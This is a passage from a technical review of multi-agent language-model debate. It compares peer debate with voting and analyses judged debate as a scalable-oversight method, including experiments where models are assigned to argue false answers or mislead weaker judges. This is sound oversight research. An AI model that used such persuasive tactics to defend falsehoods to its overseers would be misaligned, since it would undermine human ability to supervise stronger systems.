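Between rounds 1 and 5, accuracy stays close to constant on medicine, HellaSwag, CommonSenseQA and HH-RLHF, but falls from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic and from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K. A martingale can drift by chance in a single run, but probably not this far. Even if agents' average accuracy on a typical formal logic question moved up or down by 30 points, the standard error over 126 questions would be about 2.7 points, compared with the actual fall of 8.9 points. Accuracy on formal logic also dropped in every round.

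The largest change may have come between the agents' first answers (round 0 in the paper's notation) and their first revisions (round 1). The table apparently omits round 0, but the single-agent runs give an estimate of the agents' starting accuracy. By that estimate, the first exchange lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 27 points on arithmetic and 10 on GSM8K, which would be large departures from a constant belief.

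Part of the decline could still be a scoring problem. On GSM8K, Choi and colleagues found that Qwen scored 75.3% with debate and 67.0% with voting under an older method of extracting answers, but voting scored higher under their own method.

They also tested the prediction more directly on formal logic. They took the state of a debate after one round, ran the next round from it five times, and compared average accuracy before and after. Over three rounds with each of two models, the average changed by between −0.5 and +2.3 points, which is close to the prediction. But they used a sparse format, with agents connected in a ring, so the test didn't cover the fully connected debates in which accuracy on formal logic fell. Qwen also started at 36.3% accuracy in this test, far below the 49.1% of the single-agent runs, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

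Even if average accuracy stayed flat during debate, that would be weak evidence that agents update by counting their peers' answers, because accuracy stays flat whenever debate corrects as many answers as it makes wrong. The counting model more specifically predicts that each additional peer with the right answer raises an agent's belief by the same amount. GPT-4o didn't fit this prediction in the controlled groups that Hao and colleagues built. The second correct peer raised accuracy far more than the first or the third.

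### Models in which debate changes accuracy

Three papers, each replacing a different assumption, describe debates in which beliefs don't stay constant on average, or in which a better starting point improves the outcome. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) presented its model a year before *Debate or Vote*. Zhu and colleagues modify the counting model directly. *Breaking the Martingale Curse* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes AceMAD, a method that changes how much weight each agent has.

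| Model | Assumption in the counting model | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Estornell and Liu | Each answer adds one to a count | Each message multiplies the weight of the interpretations it fits |
| Zhu and colleagues, confidence | Every answer adds the same amount | An answer adds an amount equal to its stated confidence |
| Zhu and colleagues, diverse start | The first answers are a random sample | The first answers are a selection chosen for variety |
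| Liu and colleagues | Every agent has equal weight | Agents that predict their peers' beliefs well gain weight |

#### Shared misconceptions

In Estornell and Liu's model, an agent reads the question and its peers' messages, infers an underlying concept, and answers based on it. The agent weights each concept by the product of the concept's prior probability, the probability of the question given the concept, and the probability of each peer's message given the concept. Because these probabilities are multiplied, repeated messages have a compounding effect.

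Suppose the question alone makes the right interpretation twice as likely as a wrong one, and each of three peers sends a message that is three times as likely under the wrong interpretation. The odds for the right one fall from 2:1 to 2:27, a probability of about 7%. An agent that started with counts (2, 1) and added one count for each of three wrong answers would still give the right interpretation a probability of 33%. Three equally strong messages for the right interpretation would instead raise its probability from 67% to 98% under the first method.

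Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar messages grows, the concept they share eventually outweighs everything else, including the question. They also prove that expected accuracy at the end of debate falls as more agents share a misconception. A vote on the first answers also gets worse when more agents share a misconception, so this second result doesn't show that debate is worse than voting. The first result holds in the limit of very many messages, while most debates have three to ten agents.

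In one experiment, language models received 11 responses, some giving a randomly chosen answer and the rest giving another. The models became more likely to repeat the chosen answer as more of the responses contained it. The counting model also predicts this, so the result shows that majorities have influence but does not show that the effect of repetition compounds.

#### Confidence that tracks correctness

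Zhu and colleagues also assume identical agents that all see one another, but each answer adds its stated confidence to a count, rather than adding one. If agents are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, debate should move their beliefs toward the truth. Suppose the agents with counts (3, 2) state a confidence of 0.8 for right answers and 0.4 for wrong ones. After one round, their expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to 0.638. If the two confidences are swapped, it falls to 0.561.

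According to the theorem, the expected belief rises whenever right answers receive more than their share of the total confidence on average. That condition isn't quite enough, because the proof treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. In one counterexample, two agents have counts (1, 1), wrong answers always have a confidence of 0.45, and right answers have a confidence of either 1 or 0.01 with equal probability. Right answers have the higher average confidence, 0.505, but the expected belief after one round falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.496. The expected belief does not fall under the stricter condition that every right answer has at least as much confidence as every wrong one.

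Language models don't meet either condition automatically. Zhu and colleagues measured how often a model gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one on a set of hard questions. Qwen2.5-7B did so 57.6% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B did so 64.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. Training the models to state their confidence more accurately raised these rates to 75.4% and 76.3%. Upward drift is more plausible after that training, but many wrong answers would still have more influence than right ones.

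Their other proposal changes the starting answers, not the updating rule. It samples ten answers and selects five that differ as much as possible, so that the debate starts with the most distinct answers. The proof that this helps assumes that debate is more likely to succeed when it starts with more distinct answers. In a model where agents only count answers, however, the share of right answers matters, not just whether one is present. If seven of ten answers are right and the other three are all different, the selection contains two right answers out of five, and the share drops from 70% to 40%. If one answer is right and the other nine share the same mistake, the share rises from 10% to 20%. Selecting for variety therefore helps when right answers are rare, but it can hurt when they are common unless agents can recognize them.

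#### Predicting what other agents believe

AceMAD assumes that an agent with the right answer to a misleading question may know that the others will be misled, while the others expect everyone to agree with them. Each agent states its own belief and predicts the average belief of its peers. Liu and colleagues score the prediction as one minus the squared distance between the predicted and actual probabilities. They multiply the agent's weight by exp(ηs), where s is the score and η sets how fast weights change. The final decision uses squared weights.

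Suppose four agents give the right answer a probability of 0.1 and expect their peers to do the same, while a fifth gives it 0.9 and correctly predicts the others' 0.1. The fifth agent scores 1. The other four each score 0.92 because they predicted 0.1, but the fifth agent raises their peers' average to 0.3. With η set to 2, as in the experiments, the team's weighted probability for the right answer rises from 0.26 to 0.42 after three rounds and 0.54 after five, at which point the fifth agent determines the outcome.

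The proof assumes that the agent with the right answer keeps a scoring advantage in every round and that no agent changes its belief. All of the improvement comes from changing the weights, so the result would hold even if the agents never read one another's arguments, and it doesn't show that discussion makes agents more accurate. The proof also requires η to stay below a limit that depends on the current weights, and a fixed value of 2 may exceed it.

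The score does not depend on which answer is correct. If the four agents in the example were right and the lone dissenter was wrong, the same calculation would overturn a correct majority after five rounds. The method therefore works only if dissenters who predict the majority well are right more often than the majority. This is more likely in the experiments, because Liu and colleagues selected questions that a single agent had answered correctly in at most one of five attempts.

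On those questions, ordinary debate averaged 22.1% and a majority vote 14.0%, which Liu and colleagues present as evidence against the martingale account. The counting model also allows debate to beat the vote when the right answer starts in the minority, but the gain in the three-agent example was only 0.6 points. The eight-point gain suggests that real agents do more than count answers. However, the model usually gets the selected questions wrong, so debate had few right answers to lose.

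## Tests of mixed teams, personas and changed debate rules

Supporters can reply that most of these trials tested the wrong version of debate. Copies of one model learned from the same data and tend to make the same mistakes, so they gain little from debating each other. The plain format also gives agents no reliable way to tell a sound answer from a popular one. Human experts on a panel know different things and can tell each other how sure they are. On this view, debate should work once the agents differ and the rules favor good evidence.

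ReConcile, which Chen, Saha and Bansal introduced in 2023, was an early method built on this idea. Different models hold a round-table discussion. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes the models as refining their answers over several rounds, with each answer weighted by confidence, until they reach consensus.

### Four kinds of diversity

Agents can differ in the model they run on, in their prompts (for example, through an assigned persona) or in their sampling temperature. These differences are meant to make their answers more varied, but they don't always succeed. Without them, the answers vary little. Zhu and colleagues found that five responses from Qwen2.5-7B contained only 1.45 distinct answers on average, and five from Llama-3.1-8B contained 1.92.

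Agents' answers converge during debate, so diversity helps only if agents can recognize the right answer while at least one of them still holds it. Across 26,624 questions, Zhu and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation between the variety of first answers and the gain from debate, but it was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. Variety therefore accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in the gain.

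### Mixed teams and votes over the same models

To find out whether discussion helps a mixed team, researchers must compare the debate with a vote among the same models. If three models are each right on 70% of questions and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them is right 78.4% of the time without any discussion. Three copies of one model that is right 70% of the time, and that always make the same mistakes, still score 70% when they vote. A debate among the three different models that scored 78% would beat the copies by eight points even if the discussion had added nothing.

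Zhang and colleagues proposed Heter-MAD, in which an agent uses a model picked at random from a pool each time it replies. They report that this improved all five of the debate methods they had tested. The result supports mixing models, but it doesn't show that debate is the best way to use the mixture. Voting among the same models might improve results as much, and adding a stronger model to a pool can raise the score by itself.

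The *Beyond Symmetric Agents* experiments include the missing control. In the main comparison, 80 teams of three different models debated for three rounds, so each team produced nine answers per question. In the control, each of the same three models answered three times independently, and one vote over all nine answers decided the result. Smaller trials used two or four models, with one model appearing twice. The table gives averages over arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonSenseQA.

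| Team | Teams tested | Debate (%) | Vote over the same models (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 80 | 88.4 | 89.4 | −1.04 (−1.61 to −0.52) |
| Two models, stronger one twice | 15 | 83.0 | 85.7 | −2.68 (−5.33 to −0.65) |
| Two models, weaker one twice | 15 | 79.8 | 81.4 | −1.63 (−4.62 to +1.02) |
| Four models, strongest one twice | 20 | 91.9 | 91.8 | +0.04 (−0.39 to +0.50) |
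| Four models, weakest one twice | 20 | 90.5 | 90.0 | +0.56 (−0.34 to +1.41) |

The three-model teams lost by a similar margin, 0.93 points, on a second set of questions. The deficit is small, and the median difference across teams and tasks was zero. But debate uses extra computation, which only a win would justify, and it won in only 83 of 320 combinations of team and task.

Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. This is the paper's best evidence that different models make better critics. Debate can still lose to the vote, because the first-round majority comes from only three answers and the control draws six more, which can correct many of the same mistakes. The rate also leaves out the right majorities that debate overturned. Mixed teams with a wrong majority may also more often include a model that answered correctly, so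 the higher rate could reflect which models were on the team rather than how well they argued.

On knowledge questions, debate among weak and middling models beat the team's best member working alone by at least ten points in 19 combinations of team and task. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points for debate and 16.4 for the vote. The vote gained more even though the cases were chosen for debate's success, which suggests that the benefit came from pooling the models.

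Debate worked best in teams of capable models. Teams of three strong models scored 93.7% with debate and 93.2% with the vote, a significant but small difference, while teams of one middling and two weak models scored 80.8% with debate and 83.7% with the vote. Debate's clearest advantage was on MMLU, where it beat the vote by 2.8 points in four-model teams with the weakest member duplicated. This was one of 20 combinations of team type and task, so the result needs repeating. Larger models might make better use of one another's arguments.

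Weighting each vote by the model's measured accuracy on the task, which requires some questions with known answers, widened the three-model vote's lead from 1.04 to 1.35 points. The weights came from the same questions used to measure that lead, which could exaggerate the benefit, but they also gave a 1.35-point lead on the second set.

### When weaker agents mislead stronger ones

A mixed team can also expose a good model to bad arguments. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates among three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate, using five samples of 100 questions per test. Each cell shows accuracy before and after debate.

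| Team | CommonSenseQA (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
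| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

The last two rows show the clearest sign of harm from a weaker peer. Three Llamas lost between 3.4 and 4.4 points by debating, and replacing one of them with Mistral roughly doubled the loss on every test. The two Llamas could outvote Mistral, so when both started with the right answer, the team could get the question wrong only if at least one of them changed its answer. But the Llamas also lost accuracy without Mistral, so the weaker model made an existing problem worse. Many of the smaller changes for the GPT teams could be due to chance.

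Ties may explain some of the gains. The team with one of each model started at 57.8% on MMLU, although GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%, so the first vote was losing many of GPT-4o-mini's correct answers. Debate raised the team's score to 63.4%, still far below GPT-4o-mini alone. Only one mixed team, two copies of GPT-4o-mini with one Llama, beat GPT-4o-mini alone on any test after debating, scoring 94.6% against 93.2% on GSM8K.

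Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, 7.6% of answers changed from wrong to right, and 4.0% changed from right to wrong. The two experiments used similar prompts but mostly different models, so which change is more common probably depends on the models.

Wynn and colleagues also tried to discourage agreement for its own sake. Their prompt promised each agent a payoff for giving the true answer and told it to maximize that payoff, but gave it no new way to find that answer. Agents abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

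### Personas and sampling temperature

Personas are an easy substitute for different models, since they only require a different prompt. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, personas lowered the average accuracy of three-agent debates from 84.4% to 81.9%. Accuracy fell most on CommonSenseQA, from 78.3% to 73.9%.

The experiments tested whether diversity itself caused the loss by comparing teams of similar and dissimilar personas. A program used the model's internal activity to convert each of 50 persona descriptions into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. For two personas with similarity c, the diversity score is 1 − c², which is zero for identical personas and one for unrelated ones. The same idea extends to three personas, whose score is the determinant of their table of similarities. Each model then debated as each of 11 teams, from the most similar to the most diverse.

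| Personas | GSM8K, change from plain debate (points) | MMLU (points) | CommonSenseQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most alike | −4.3 | −4.2 | −7.3 |
| Most varied | −2.7 | −1.3 | −4.4 |

The most similar personas did the most damage, so using personas at all seems to be the problem, and varying them recovers part of the loss. But more varied personas didn't make agents disagree more in the first round, so researchers should measure how varied the answers are rather than infer it from the prompts.

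The paper suggests that playing a role uses up capacity that small models need to answer the question. The loss was smaller for stronger models, which fits this explanation. But a persona might also change how a model formats its answer, and some individual results were extreme. On arithmetic, personas lowered Ministral-3-8B from 96% to 54% and raised Phi-4 from 66% to 93%. All the personas in these teams were deliberately odd, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, so the results don't rule out a benefit from sensible professional roles.

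Varying the temperature had no detectable effect. Votes over answers sampled at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.0 scored 0.1 to 0.4 points lower than votes at a single temperature, a difference that could easily be chance. This test used independent answers, so it is only indirect evidence about debate.

### Changed rules and their use of correct answers

Some proposals keep the agents identical and change the debate rules instead. Several of them use the correct answers at some stage, which affects how their results should be interpreted.

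| Change | Where it uses correct answers |
|---|---|
| Start from varied answers | Nowhere |
| Share calibrated confidence | In training |
| Reward predictions about peers | In selecting the test questions |
| Lock in right answers | During the debate |
| Require consensus instead of a vote | Nowhere |
| Debate only after disagreement | Nowhere |
| Encourage independence in likely switchers | Nowhere |
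| Encourage independence only in agents that are right | During the debate |

Using correct answers in training is normal, provided the model can work without them afterward. A method that uses them during the debate can't work on a question whose answer nobody knows.

#### Varied first answers and calibrated confidence

Zhu and colleagues tested their two proposals with five copies of a model debating over five rounds. The first proposal is to start the debate from the five most varied of ten answers. The second is to have the copies share calibrated confidence, for which they trained the model to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10 and to take the other copies' ratings into account.

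The training reward is proportional to log w if the answer is right and to log(1 − w) if it is wrong, where w is the confidence, rescaled to lie between zero and one. A wrong answer earns −2.3 units at a confidence of 0.9 but only −0.9 units at 0.6. The average reward is highest when the confidence equals the true chance of being right, so overstating confidence lowers it. The training also rewards right answers directly.

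The table averages the results over six tests: GSM8K, CommonSenseQA, HellaSwag, MMLU, graduate-level science and school science.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Plain debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with confidence training | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Both changes | 76.0 | 70.8 |
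| Varied answers, training without the confidence reward | 74.0 | 70.0 |

Both changes clearly improved on plain debate. Their lead over voting is less certain, because the vote used only five answers, while the debates from varied answers used 30 and plain debate used 25. A fair comparison would use a vote over 30 answers. On MMLU, the five-answer vote still beat debate from varied answers by about two points for both models.

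When the agents started from varied answers, the share of questions with at least one right answer among the five rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Final accuracy rose much less, so agents often failed to choose the right answer when they had it. The 12-point rise for Qwen is surprisingly large, because the selection added only 0.16 distinct answers per question. If both figures cover the same questions, about three-quarters of the added answers would have to be right.

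Confidence training has better support. The last two rows of the table differ only in the confidence reward, which added about two points for Qwen and one for Llama. The trained models also beat the vote by 1.5 to 6.2 points on the two science tests, which weren't part of the training. But the vote was among untrained models, and training that rewards right answers could improve a model even when it works alone. A vote among the trained models would separate that improvement from the benefit of debate.

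#### Predicting what peers believe

AceMAD, which gives more weight to agents that predict their peers' beliefs well, has the largest reported gain. Liu and colleagues report that it scored 20.31% above standard debate. They also report that removing the peer predictions lowered performance by 14.6%, which suggests that the predictions contribute to the gain and that it isn't due only to extra discussion.

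However, the test questions were chosen because a single agent usually gets them wrong, so a rule that overturns majorities will rarely discard a correct answer. Even a rule that always picked the second most common answer might do well. Liu and colleagues also found that plain debate's advantage over voting varied greatly across these tests. It was 15.8 points on a set of school science questions but only 0.3 on a test of logic. AceMAD needs to be tested on unselected questions, where a lone dissenter is often wrong, and compared with a control that reweights the agents' first answers without debate.

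#### Locking in right answers

Choi and colleagues tested a rule under which an agent that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate, while agents with wrong answers continue to revise. This sets the vulnerability rate to zero, as stopping at the right answer does in self-correction.

Such a rule would make almost any process look accurate. An agent that guessed at random among four options in every round would be right 25% of the time at first and 76% after five rounds. Choi and colleagues present the rule as an oracle, meaning it relies on knowing the correct answers. It shows how much protecting right answers would help, but it doesn't provide a way to identify them.

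#### Voting or consensus

Kaesberg and colleagues compared decision rules in teams of three copies of Llama 3 8B, each with an automatically generated expert persona. Under the consensus rules, agents discuss one solution until more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them agree. Under the voting rules, they discuss for three rounds and then choose among several proposals. The table averages three rules of each type and leaves out approval voting, which lets agents vote for as many proposals as they like. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because agents often voted for everything.

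| Test | Single answer, step by step (%) | Voting (%) | Consensus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Multi-step yes-or-no questions | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus suits knowledge questions and voting suits reasoning. The first three rows lean toward consensus, but the leads are small and vary between runs. On MMLU, a one-agent, one-vote rule scored 53.3%, almost the same as consensus. Voting's advantage on reasoning comes entirely from two tests. On the murder mysteries, voting nearly doubled the score of a single answer. That effect is suspiciously large for a decision rule and could involve how the program read the answers.

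The agents also talked for longer under voting, averaging 3.38 rounds compared with 1.42 under consensus, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decision rule. A vote before any discussion would have shown whether the discussion helped. In a separate trial on the yes-or-no questions, accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds before the vote and to rise slightly with more agents.

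Their other proposals limit how much agents influence each other. Having every agent draft an answer before any discussion raised performance by up to 3.3%, and a format that also restricts later communication raised it by up to 7.4%. In their default format, agents speak in turn, so later speakers have already seen an answer. The method of Du and colleagues starts with independent drafts, so the gain from drafting first supports a feature that plain debate already has.

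#### Debating only after disagreement

Saving debate for questions on which the first answers differ is an obvious way to cut costs. When Hu and colleagues used debate only if three voters all gave different answers, the gains of 1.3 and 1.7 points could have been chance. They argue that this kind of disagreement identifies questions on which debate is safe, because it rarely turns a right vote wrong there. But the vote is rarely right on such questions, so debate has little to spoil. Their counts allow a fairer measure, the share of right votes that debate lost:

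| First votes | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Ministral-3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 27 | 11 |
| Two to one | 40 | 28 |
| All different | 17 | 50 |

When all the votes differed, debate lost two of Llama's 12 right answers and nine of Ministral's 18. The numbers are small, but they give no reason to think that debaters keep right answers more often when everyone disagrees. The rule may still be worthwhile, because votes with no majority produce few right answers for debate to lose.

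Hu and colleagues also trained programs on questions with known answers to predict when debate would help, but none did better than the simple rule. They then asked Llama to criticize its own answer when the vote was unanimous, hoping it would change only the doubtful answers. It changed all 127, so the changes could not be used to identify which questions needed a debate. The prompt asked for a reason the answer might be wrong, and that alone may have caused the changes.

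### Why harmful changes are hard to filter out

An ideal rule would let agents correct errors but stop them from abandoning right answers. Hao and colleagues gave an independence prompt to agents likely to switch answers, and it reduced both helpful and harmful changes. The largest drop, 5.5 points, was in switches from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy among these agents changed by −0.8 points (95% interval −3.5 to +2.0).

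It was difficult to choose which agents to target. Hao and colleagues scored their predictions by how often they ranked a randomly chosen case of switching above a randomly chosen case without it, so guessing would score 50%. The predictions scored 80% for whether an agent would adopt a peer's answer, but only 66% for whether it would replace a right answer with a wrong one. The version that did raise accuracy used the correct answers to exclude agents whose initial answers were wrong.

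Yibo Hu argues in *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) that any such filter faces the same obstacle. A change does harm only if it replaces a right answer, so a filter must be able to tell right first answers from wrong ones, which is the knowledge the model lacked. On the same kind of scale, the best signals of a model's own correctness scored between 64% and 89% across six model families. These signals included the model's stated confidence, the probabilities of its answers and its internal activity.

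In Hu's experiments, a filter based on confidence had to block most helpful changes to catch about 95% of harmful ones. Altering the model's internal activity so that it relied more or less on its own answers changed how often it revised them, but harmful and helpful changes rose and fell together. Mixing models didn't solve the problem either, as mixed groups scored 60–66% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, while their best members scored 71–77%.

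The logical point is sound, but filtering on an imperfect signal can still raise accuracy if it blocks enough harmful changes. In the main experiments, agents saw only how many peers chose each answer, sometimes with their average confidence. A filter could also use evidence that appears after the model's first attempt, such as a peer's proof or the result of running some code, which could reveal that the original answer was wrong. Yibo Hu likewise recommends adding information before agents revise, for example from an outside verifier or from peers whose errors are less alike.

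### Teams doing longer work

Agent teams can also take on longer work, such as software projects, where there may be no single answer to vote on. If the members divide up the work instead of all answering the same question, debate accuracy is only indirect evidence of how well they will do. Still, the debate experiments give reason to doubt that agents will catch one another's mistakes just because they can communicate. Members might also check less carefully if they can leave it to someone else, which question-answering debates don't test.

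## Experiments in which a judge decides between debaters

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed judged debates in which each side gains exactly what the other loses. The judge can be a person or a model weaker than the debaters. A debater that changes its answer loses, whereas agents in a peer debate are free to change theirs. Researchers study judged debates as a form of scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that know more or reason better than the supervisor.

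The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge could never compare every destination but can assess each point. If Alice had switched her answer to Hawaii halfway through, she should have lost, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. In a peer debate, by contrast, agents are supposed to drop an answer for a better one.

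In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge that can do only quick calculations can still reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE, a class that includes very hard problems such as finding perfect play in games with a limited number of moves. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since real debaters aren't perfect and real judges make mistakes.

"AI Safety via Debate" includes a small test with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image-recognition network, saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit, the judge chose the right digit 88.9% of the time. Much of that improvement comes from the judge having two digits to choose from instead of ten. When it could still choose any digit, accuracy with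 debate was 74.4%.

### What the baselines measure

In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Most later experiments assign them opposite answers, so one debater has to defend a wrong answer. Researchers then compare the judge's accuracy after a debate to several baselines.

| Arm | What the judge gets | What the comparison with debate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question and the possible answers | Whether the whole procedure helps |
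| Consultancy | Arguments from one adviser, who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer | The effect of adding an opponent |
| Open consultancy | Arguments from one adviser, who chooses which answer to defend | The same, without forcing the adviser to defend an answer it rejects |
| Double consultancy | Separate arguments for both answers, from advisers who don't see each other's | The effect of the debaters' replies to each other |
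| Judge with full access | The source text that the debaters can see | How much accuracy the judge loses by relying on the debaters |

Consultancy is the same kind of control as the no-peer condition in peer debate. The judge still reads arguments, usually with the same total length limit, and only the opponent is missing. The baseline in which the judge answers alone is closer to the single answer in earlier comparisons, since any part of the debate procedure could explain debate's lead over it.

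Ordinary consultancy is a weak baseline, because a judge who always trusts the adviser gets only half the answers right. In a debate, someone always defends the right answer. Debate's lead over consultancy therefore combines the benefit of hearing both sides with the benefit of letting them answer each other. Double consultancy separates these two benefits. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), it was the strongest baseline in the experiments that introduced it.

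### Debates about a text the judge can't read

The first clear successes came from debates in which the debaters had read a story and the judge had not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them experienced competitive debaters, to argue and judge questions about science-fiction stories. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same collection of questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and both people and language models as judges.

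| Debaters | Judge | Judge alone (%) | Consultancy (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 74 | 84 |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 80 | 78 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |

Michael and colleagues didn't test how well judges answered alone, but in 91% of debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Adding an opponent helped judges when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at defending falsehoods. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued unopposed for the wrong answer, but only 60% of the time when a human consultant did. The comparison between human debate and human consultancy is not perfectly controlled,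 because the consultancies began months after the debates and the participants changed over time.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and picking the one a model rated most likely to be convincing. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This matters for training because learning to win debates makes a model more persuasive.

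Both experiments depended on genuine quotes. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. Debate also only partly made up for the judge not seeing the story. A model judge was right 76% of the time with debate and 92.5% of the time when it read the story.

### Debates about a problem the judge can see

Future AI systems may have read more than their supervisors and may also reason better. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks in which the judge and debaters see the same information. They used nine tasks in all, with Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and four models as judges. Debate beat ordinary consultancy across all tasks. It clearly beat the judge answering alone only on tasks where the debaters could read a text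 hidden from the judge, and even on those the weakest judge did not benefit.

On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. Gemma 7B is a small model and may have been too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger debater to learn from.

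Debate's advantage over consultancy also largely disappeared when the adviser could choose its answer. Judges in open consultancy believed the adviser about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong choices but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Because the adviser chose correctly on 71–88% of questions, the drop in accepting right choices affected more questions, and debate did not raise overall accuracy. In peer debate, the effects of recovery and vulnerability rates on accuracy likewise depend on how many answers start out right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues argue, though, that for training it matters most that judges don't reward wrong answers.

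In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with open consultancy, using newer models. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a grid puzzle, and a second copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to detecting right solutions and detecting wrong ones. The last two columns, based on a review of transcripts, show how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

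| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's lead over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy (%) | Judge checked, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
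| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

Debate helped three of the five pairs. In those pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. These differences may explain when debate helps, but the evidence comes from only five pairs. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. A simpler prompt halved the first pair's gain to 7.3 points.

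Elasky and colleagues found that almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later replies left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairs, so one independent critique did as well as a full debate. On the programming tasks, using two consultants still did worse than debate, which suggests that the critique matters more than the extra computation. However, judges in the successful pairs scored within three points of the critic's own classifications, so they may have done little more than follow the critic. That works while the critic is honest, but these critics chose their own positions and weren't trained to win, so the experiment doesn't show how judges would cope with a critic trying to mislead them.

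### People and models as judges

Debates can also help people who start with a mistaken view, though the evidence is weaker than the main accuracy figures suggest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

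Those percentages mean that 38 and then 53 of the 92 people who read debates answered correctly, compared with 41 and then 39 of the 80 who read consultancies. The debate group happened to start ten percentage points behind and finished nine ahead. Its improvement is statistically significant, but its final score isn't clearly better than the consultancy group's or than chance. If all 92 people had guessed the second time, about 46 would have been right, so roughly half of the gain could be recovery from an unlucky start.

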